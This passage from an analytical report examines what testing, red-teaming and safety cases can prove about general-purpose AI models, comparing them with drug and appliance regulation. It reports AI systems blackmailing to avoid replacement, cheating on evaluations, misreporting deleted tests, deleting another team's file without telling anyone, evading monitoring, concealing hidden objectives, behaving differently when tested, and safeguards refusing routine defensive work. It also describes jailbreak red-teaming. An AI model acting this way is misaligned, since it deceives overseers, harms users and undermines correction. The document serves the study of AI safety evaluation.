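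In the European Union the manufacturer then puts a CE mark on the kettle to declare that it meets all the EU laws that require the mark. No public authority approves the kettle first, and the manufacturer may test it in its own laboratory. The manufacturer must assess the risks, keep a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity. If it has followed a standard that the EU recognises for this purpose, the authorities presume that the kettle meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For some riskier products, such as gas appliances and many medical devices, the law also requires an independent "notified body" to take part in the assessment.

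A third-party mark adds the judgement of an organisation other than the manufacturer. UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, tests samples of a product against a published standard. If they pass, the manufacturer may use the UL mark, and UL's inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the product hasn't changed. UL is a separate company but not financially independent of the manufacturer, which pays for the testing and inspections. The mark covers only the hazards in the standard, not how long the product will last.

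Some faulty appliances still reach the market. European authorities can test products on sale and order dangerous ones off the market, and American companies must promptly report serious hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But owners have to hear about a recall and act on it. In 2015 Whirlpool disclosed that fluff could catch fire in millions of tumble dryers in British homes. It offered to modify them, but hundreds of thousands of unmodified dryers were probably still in use four years later, when it began a full recall.

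### The same conditions for a general-purpose model

Drug companies and kettle makers can support claims that their products are safe because the product stays the same, its uses are limited, the tested sample resembles the kettles later sold or the patients later treated, somebody understands how the product fails, and there is a way to withdraw it. The table compares a general-purpose model with drugs and kettles on these points, and on three others where AI developers have an advantage.

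| Condition | Drugs and appliances | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable product | The formulation or design stays the same for years, and significant changes need new approval or assessment. | Developers replace models within months and change instructions and filters in between. They can freeze a version for a particular customer. |
| Bounded use | A drug has a stated condition, population and dose. A kettle heats water. | Users can ask for almost anything. A business can narrow the use by building a product for one task. |
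| Representative sample | Trial patients have the condition, and one kettle closely resembles the next. | Nobody has a list of future requests to sample from. Past conversations help with ordinary use but less with new kinds of misuse. |
| Understood ways of failing | Engineers understand kettles well. Pharmacologists understand drugs less completely. | Developers often cannot explain why a model fails, and a small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. |
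| Route for recall | Regulators can order products off the market, but have trouble reaching those already in homes. | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers for everyone. It cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. |
| Repeatable tests | One pivotal trial may take years and cost $30 million to $150 million, by Prasad and Makary's figures. | **Favours AI.** A developer can rerun thousands of test requests on each new version within hours. |
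| Fast updates | A new drug label depends on doctors reading it, and a repair depends on owners responding. | **Favours AI.** A developer can change a filter for every user of its service on the same day. |
| Complete logs | Surveillance relies heavily on reports from doctors, patients and owners, who often do not report harm. | **Favours AI.** A developer can record every request and reply on its own servers, subject to privacy limits. |

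The sample and the understanding of failure matter most, because each can partly make up for a lack of the other. Engineers understand how kettles fail so well that they can learn a great deal from testing one. Pharmacologists cannot predict every effect of a new drug on the body, so they give it to several hundred people who resemble the future patients. Developers of general-purpose models usually lack both a comparable understanding of failure and a similarly representative sample.

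Deliberate misuse makes the sample even less representative. Some chatbot users look for wording that gets past the safeguards, and they will share it when they find it. Patients in a drug trial don't try to cause side effects, and few people try to make a kettle dangerous. A test of a thousand ordinary requests could therefore represent most chatbot users very well but reveal little about what happens when someone tries to get past the safeguards.

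Cheap, repeatable tests of an AI model are valuable only if the model behaves in them as it does in real use, and some models can distinguish the two. A fast update fixes a known failure but also changes the product, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests. A drug company corrects problems slowly, but the evidence it has gathered continues to apply to the drug it sells.

Logs are perhaps the most promising of the three. With suitable privacy protections, a developer could look for signs of harm across millions of conversations instead of waiting for someone to report it. But logs record only the conversation. If a user has the model write a fraudulent email and sends it from her own account, the developer may never learn that anyone fell for it, and the victim has no way of knowing which model wrote it. With downloaded models, the developer does not see the conversation either.

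An organisation can make a safety claim for an AI model much like a drug's if it sets similar limits on what the claim covers. Suppose a hospital uses one frozen version of a model to summarise discharge notes for adult patients, and a doctor checks each summary. The hospital can count the serious errors in the model's summaries of a random sample of past notes and compare them with those in summaries that doctors write unaided. It can then state which patients and kinds of note the result covers, collect reports of later errors, and test again before any update. This would not establish whether the same model is safe for a teenager asking about diets, just as a drug's approval for migraine is little evidence that it is safe to use for epilepsy.

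## What a series of passed tests can establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations on a new model in an afternoon, checks each for one kind of failure, such as a usable phishing email, and finds none. The developer can then calculate the highest failure rate that remains plausible. In a product with many users, that rate would allow a surprising number of failures. The calculation is simple, but it relies on assumptions about the tests and the model that are harder to satisfy.

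### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

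p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 20 tests without a failure it gives 15 per cent, while the exact answer is 13.9 per cent. For thousands of tests the difference is negligible.

After 10,000 clean test conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,333. At 100 million conversations a day, that is up to 30,000 failures a day. The developer needs about three million clean test conversations to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

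| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that limit, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The upper limit is not an estimate. The true rate may be one in a billion, or zero. A single failure in the 10,000 would raise the limit only to about 1 in 2,100, so a developer who finds one failure and a developer who finds none have learned fairly similar things about the rate, although their press offices would probably describe the results very differently. How much the limit matters depends on the failure. A service might survive 30,000 rude replies a day, but not 30,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent. (The same arithmetic is why small drug trials miss rare side effects.)

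In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no information about a system's failure rate. After any period without failure, this observer should give even odds that the first failure will come within another period of the same length. After 10,000 conversations without failure, for example, the observer should give even odds of a failure within the next 10,000, which a service with 100 million conversations a day handles in about nine seconds.

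Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but most of their confidence then comes from that reason rather than from the tests. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, engineers want to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. They can reach that confidence only if they essentially had it before testing.

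### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers who build aircraft software encountered these numbers decades ago. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting that requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

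In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

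Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each was negligible alone, but a system may contain many such faults.

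AI developers can test far more easily than aircraft makers could, because they can run conversations on thousands of machines at once. Three million tests are feasible, though 300 million would mean simulating three full days of the service's traffic. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers had made very extensive testing possible. They argue that other doubts then become more important, particularly whether the apparatus that runs the tests and judges the results can be trusted.

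This doubt applies strongly to chatbots, because nobody can read three million conversations and developers often use another model to judge them. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 conversations, people have to read 3,000 flagged transcripts to confirm that a run of three million was clean.

Neither of the 1993 papers shows that software reliability can never be measured. Littlewood and Strigini object to writers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit, and say that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

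### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

The rule of three uses only whether the model passed each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to extract more information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks harmless if a tester sends it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

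As people send more requests, the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so fairly regularly. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points lay close to a straight line. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to predict the largest elicitation probability in a much larger set of requests.

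To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the most serious errors because they would reassure a developer who should be worried.

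Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will. A tester who sent any one of them a hundred times would probably see only refusals.

The method goes further than the rule of three because it also assumes that the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. One day of 100 million conversations is 100,000 times larger than a set of 1,000 tests, and checking the forecast at that scale would require the very large number of tests that the method is meant to avoid. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and later requests from the same source, but people who want to misuse a model change their requests when the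 first ones fail.

A forecast estimates how often a failure will occur but gives no example of it, and a developer needs examples to fix it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour from a given model. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples ordinary replies until some show the behaviour, then trains the model on those. Because it needs a few natural examples, it cannot help with a failure that never appeared in the test.

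### Three assumptions about the test and the model

The rule of three applies only to conversations like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the developer left out of the test, perhaps a long exchange with someone in distress, and that the model handles one in ten of these badly. The service would have 10,000 such failures a day, and the developer could run ten million more tests of the usual kind without seeing any.

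The tests also have to be independent. A developer can easily reach 10,000 tests by rewording 100 requests 100 times each. If the model responds in the same way to every rewording of a request, this amounts to 100 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

Sampling real use avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and from users of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so they may not represent coding agents in general. Developers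 also cannot collect such data until some people are using the model.

Tests for dangerous abilities depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can give the model better tools, worked examples, more attempts or extra training on the task, and if they do too little, the model looks less capable than it is. For example, if a model succeeds at a task in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while a user who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. A poor score is therefore good evidence of inability only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined user would.

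A good score can mislead too, because a model may seem to have completed a hard task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching the internet for published solutions. Testers have to read how a model reached its answer before they credit it with the ability.

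The upper limit also applies only to the version of the model that the developer tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The same reasoning applies when an AI developer gives a model more training to correct a failure. It may even apply to new instructions, because Jones and colleagues suggest that telling a model to act as a health assistant might make it choose more power-seeking options.

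Automated tests are easy to rerun after each change to a model. But if a developer has used the failures on a set of tests to improve the model, that set is no longer a fair sample, because the model may now handle those requests well and similar ones no better than before.

### When a model can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The laboratory measurements were accurate but were a poor guide to what the cars emitted on the road. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, could mislead AI developers in a similar way, and it can arise without anyone programming it. A model can recognise a test from details such as an invented company name or an unrealistically tidy dilemma. Test results can mislead even if the model has no intention to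 deceive, because training that rewards good behaviour on artificial examples may produce good behaviour mainly on things that look artificial.

Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected if models recognise the tests for them. A 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues gives the clearest numbers on how behaviour can differ when a model believes it is being tested. Models worked as email agents in a fictional company, and some learned that the company was about to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since something else in a run might have affected both the belief and the behaviour.

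Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper limit given by the rule of three rises from 1 in 3,333 to 1 in 333, or 300,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit, and running more of the same kind will not change that. More realistic tests would help, as would sampling real conversations, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road.

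### Capabilities that are present and objectives that are absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a broader argument from this case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is tested would produce the same test results as a model with no hidden objective, so a developer could not tell from the results which one it has. They conclude that tests of behaviour can show that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive is absent. They accept such tests for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias or robustness to specified inputs.

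They also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and judged that almost all call for assurances that outside checkers cannot fully verify with their current access. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so this part of their case is weaker than the logical argument.

The argument holds for perfect concealment but is weaker when concealment is imperfect. If a model with a hidden objective reveals it in one test out of 1,000, it will get through 3,000 tests undetected only about 5 per cent of the time. A clean run would then cut the odds that the model has such an objective by a factor of about 20. If the model would never reveal its objective, the same run would provide no evidence. Developers usually don't know how well a model would conceal a hidden objective, so behavioural tests give some evidence that there isn't one, but nobody can say how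 much. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider if evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely without looking inside the model.

One objection to their argument is that regulators already rely on bounds from behavioural tests in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand better how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Testing alone also could not establish the failure rates that regulators wanted for aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the usual standard required a very low failure rate but allowed evidence that could not demonstrate it.

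A more promising reply is to look inside the model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find patterns in them. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. These results are impressive, but the probes are hard to use when deception is rare. If one in 10,000 of a service's 100 million daily responses were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of those 10,000 but also flag about a million honest responses, so roughly 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. It would still reduce the number of responses to check from 100 million to about one million.

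In a 2025 experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. But the successful teams also searched the training data and experimented with the model's behaviour, so the result shows the value of wider access more clearly than the value of internals. They also knew that they were looking for something, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether it has no hidden objective or the audit missed one.

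A probe detects only patterns like those in its training examples, so internal evidence also has difficulty showing that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu consider this kind of objection the strongest to their proposal to combine a probe with two other checks. Researchers would alter the parts of the model that seem responsible for a behaviour to see whether the behaviour changes, and they would compare the model before and after safety training. Agreement between the checks would be better evidence than any one of them. However, their worked example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which concerns behaviour that is present. They do not show that the same checks could establish the absence of an objective nobody has described. They also think the full set of checks is not yet practical for the largest models.

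### Comparing models on the same tests

Tests can support firmer conclusions when they compare several models on the same tasks, because an unrepresentative set of tasks matters less when every model faces it. The safety-testing company Gray Swan makes such comparisons in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. It keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

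Gray Swan report that, averaged over the 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

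With only 25 scenarios, the small gaps in this ranking mean little. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by 3.3 points on average, which could come entirely from one scenario in which Claude cheated in most runs and Astra in none. The 62-point gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for that. Each scenario can contribute at most four points to the average, so Gemini must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 of the 25. This is enough to conclude that Gemini cheats much more than Astra on tasks like these.

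The percentages apply only under the conditions of the test. In the hacking challenges that Kouremetis describes, stricter instructions and warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but made four models cheat more. Changing the instructions could therefore alter the models' ranking as well as their rates.

Results from different organisations are harder still to combine. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs on hacking tasks. That is more than ten times the rate that Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Sol. The newer model may be more honest, or hacking tasks may offer more opportunities to cheat, and these figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

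*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also infers in its headline that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The case for the converse, that a model which rarely cheats on ordinary tasks will behave well when more is at stake, is much weaker. A model that almost never cheats when it tidies a file store may not have met a situation in which cheating would gain it much, so its low rate is weak evidence about what it would do in one.

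## What red-teaming can establish

Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might, then tell the developer what worked. A method that gets past them is called a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads the red team at the British government's AI Security Institute, deals mainly with universal jailbreaks. An attacker can reuse these to get accurate, harmful help through the many steps of a real project.

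A red-teamer who gets usable instructions for a nerve agent out of a model has shown that its safeguards can fail, however many other requests it refuses. If she gets nothing, she has shown only that she did not find a way past the safeguards with the access and time she had. Concluding that there is no way past them requires assuming that she would have found one if it existed. Nobody can prove that assumption for a general-purpose model, but the details of the exercise can make it more or less believable.

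Even a successful red-teaming attack establishes less than it may seem to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

### From the brief to the retest

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise first choose a threat to test for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that broad targets, such as any "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that a broad brief would produce varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of weakness because it was easy to exploit, so harder areas may have gone untested.

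A red team with a specific brief can miss problems just outside it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes planting tempting targets in a simulated hacking task to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulations that tested for a different kind of misconduct, unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the programs and components that other organisations build on). Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The results are compatible, but a reader who had seen only the first would probably have guessed the second wrongly.

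The claim also depends on what the team can access. For the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers attacked the model without the product's filters, so a successful attack does not show that a customer could repeat it. Conversely, a tester who can only chat with a finished product learns little about what someone could do with a downloadable model, because anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the refusal training.

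A red team's skill and budget are hard to separate. Feffer and colleagues found that red teams consisted of chosen experts, crowd workers, or language models attacking other models. The crowd workers had strict time limits, while the experts were usually freer. Hours from different teams are not equivalent. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours of continuous work, 500 volunteers who try for two hours each will put in 1,000 hours and may never find it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Anthropic as reporting no universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. That is about 31 seconds per attempt, so many were presumably automated or small variations on others.

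OpenAI states the attacker's budget in one of its tests of Astra. An automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports the model's success rate for different values of n, so readers can look up the rate for the level of persistence that worries them.

The number of weaknesses a red team reports also depends on when it stops. A team that stops at its first success will report one weakness however many there are, and a team that runs out of time can report only a minimum. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, found that eleven from its catalogue worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release in June 2026. 0DIN then lost access to the model, and it rightly calls eleven a minimum. It also sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in a high count.

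Finally, the developer fixes what the team found and someone attacks the repaired system. Repeating the old attacks shows only that those attacks no longer work. OpenAI repeated the old attacks on Astra and also began a new round. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of requests. For the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. It took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

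### Time to failure

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail measure cannot distinguish the best-defended model from the worst. The institute also publishes how long its experts needed to find the jailbreaks, which distinguishes the models much better. The safety certifier UL similarly rates some safes by how many minutes they withstand skilled attackers with specified tools, and people understand that a 30-minute rating does not mean burglars cannot open the safe.

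The first two figures in the table come from the institute's report and the last two from CNAS. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours.

| System | Misuse tested | Time the institute's experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
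| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | Within 6 hours |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Hacking | Hours for a single request and reply, days for longer tasks |

The two times behind the roughly fortyfold rise between the first two models measure slightly different things. The expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes leave out the time somebody else spent discovering it. The later model required a new attack. The comparison therefore measures how much work an attacker has to add to what is already public, which helps in judging how many people could carry out such an attack. The institute expects that a novice would have taken far longer.

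Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

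The 2026 figures concern hacking and the first two concern biology, so the comparison does not show that safeguards stopped improving. Attackers had also improved. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find. A model's time to failure can therefore drop even if the model hasn't changed, so the figure needs to be reported with the test date and a description of the attackers.

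In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models tested under identical conditions. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. This refutes the claim that the model has none, but it refutes FAR.AI's claim only if the jailbreak cost less than $14,000 to find.

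All these figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak. Using one may take much less, since someone who could never have found it may be able to copy it from a forum. If a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work to find, that difficulty protects people mainly if the developer notices the attack and blocks it before it spreads.

### Thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5

The US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying a bounty for outsiders had also run for more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but said some would probably be found eventually.

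Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the institute got a jailbreak working within hours on single exchanges and within days on longer tasks. Both accounts can be true if this jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, which for Anthropic means that it bypasses the safeguards "very broadly". In that case, the exercise's headline result depended on how broad the company required a universal jailbreak to be.

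Researchers at Amazon then found another way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users.

Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It said Fable's safeguards blocked such routine defensive work only as a precaution. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than the old one did. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed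 that both were extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic is right about the Amazon finding, its claim about universal jailbreaks still holds. The red-teaming had not ruled out narrower jailbreaks, and Anthropic never said it had. But officials thought one reported bypass justified restricting the model, so the company and the government evidently disagreed about how much protection was enough.

### The charge of theatre

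Security theatre is a display that reassures people without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater". A US executive order, since revoked, had mentioned red-teaming eight times without settling which risks a team should look for, who should take part besides the developer, or how to report the results.

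The six exercises they examined differed on all these points. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three exercises, and for one of those they released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers, but not what they spent on experts. Two companies could therefore both say they had red-teamed a model even if their exercises had almost nothing in common.

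This criticism applies more to what companies tell the public than to red-teaming itself. Feffer and colleagues relied on published accounts, and they accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. There is now good evidence that some do. Davies describes finding attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reporting them and working with the companies on fixes. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours followed new layers of safeguards and more effort to find and close universal jailbreaks. Red-teaming that contributes to such a change is not theatre, though it could still be theatre if nobody changes anything afterwards.

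Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise, such as which version is being tested, what expertise the team has and who will see the results. The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. But in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for jailbreaks used for hacking, in consultation with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI says it is working with industry on a common rating system.

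Anthropic's draft has five severity levels, from informational to critical. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall because other companies have released capable models with weak safeguards, even though that makes nobody safer.

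Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule out jailbreaks at the next severity level down. A common severity scale would make such statements easier to compare, but readers would still need to know how many hours the testing took, who did it and what it covered to judge how thorough it was.

### "Red-teamed by outside experts"

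A lay reader can learn from this phrase that people outside the company tried to make the model fail, which is useful because outsiders are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. But she can't learn whether they succeeded. The UK institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, so the phrase is equally true of the model they jailbroke in ten minutes and the one that took them seven hours. The phrase also leaves out what the experts were looking for, whether the developer fixed what they found, and whether anyone attacked the version now on sale.

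A fuller description can still mislead. When the UK government announced the institute's findings, it wrote of "huge strides" but acknowledged in the same sentence that every system tested remained vulnerable. Quartz (2026) reported that governments and other organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Anthropic's models without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a fair summary of what Anthropic said, but a reader unfamiliar with the term will probably overlook "universal" and conclude that nobody got past the safeguards, although the institute had done so within hours in single exchanges.

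## What safety cases and outside audits can establish

A batch of tests or a week of red-teaming gives a developer one piece of evidence about a model. Someone still has to decide whether all the evidence together justifies deploying it. In a safety case, the developer writes down the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can look for flaws. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer get enough access to check that reasoning.

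The claim in a safety case is only that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, ask that a system be "acceptably safe". Both papers use "safe" as engineers do, to mean that the risk is tolerable, so someone has to decide what risk is tolerable before the argument can begin.

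### A small safety case

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to answer questions about savings accounts on its website. The top claim in the bank's safety case might be: "Until 31 December, version 3 of the assistant will give seriously wrong answers about savings accounts no more often than our staff do." The bank defines a seriously wrong answer as one that could cost a customer more than £100. The claim covers one version and one subject, uses the bank's staff as the comparison, and expires on a set date.

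The bank then breaks the top claim into sub-claims. It attaches evidence to each one and looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. All the details here are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant can read public product pages and reply, and can do nothing else. | An engineer inspected its permissions and a red team spent a week trying to get round them. | Another department connects it to the customer database to save time. |
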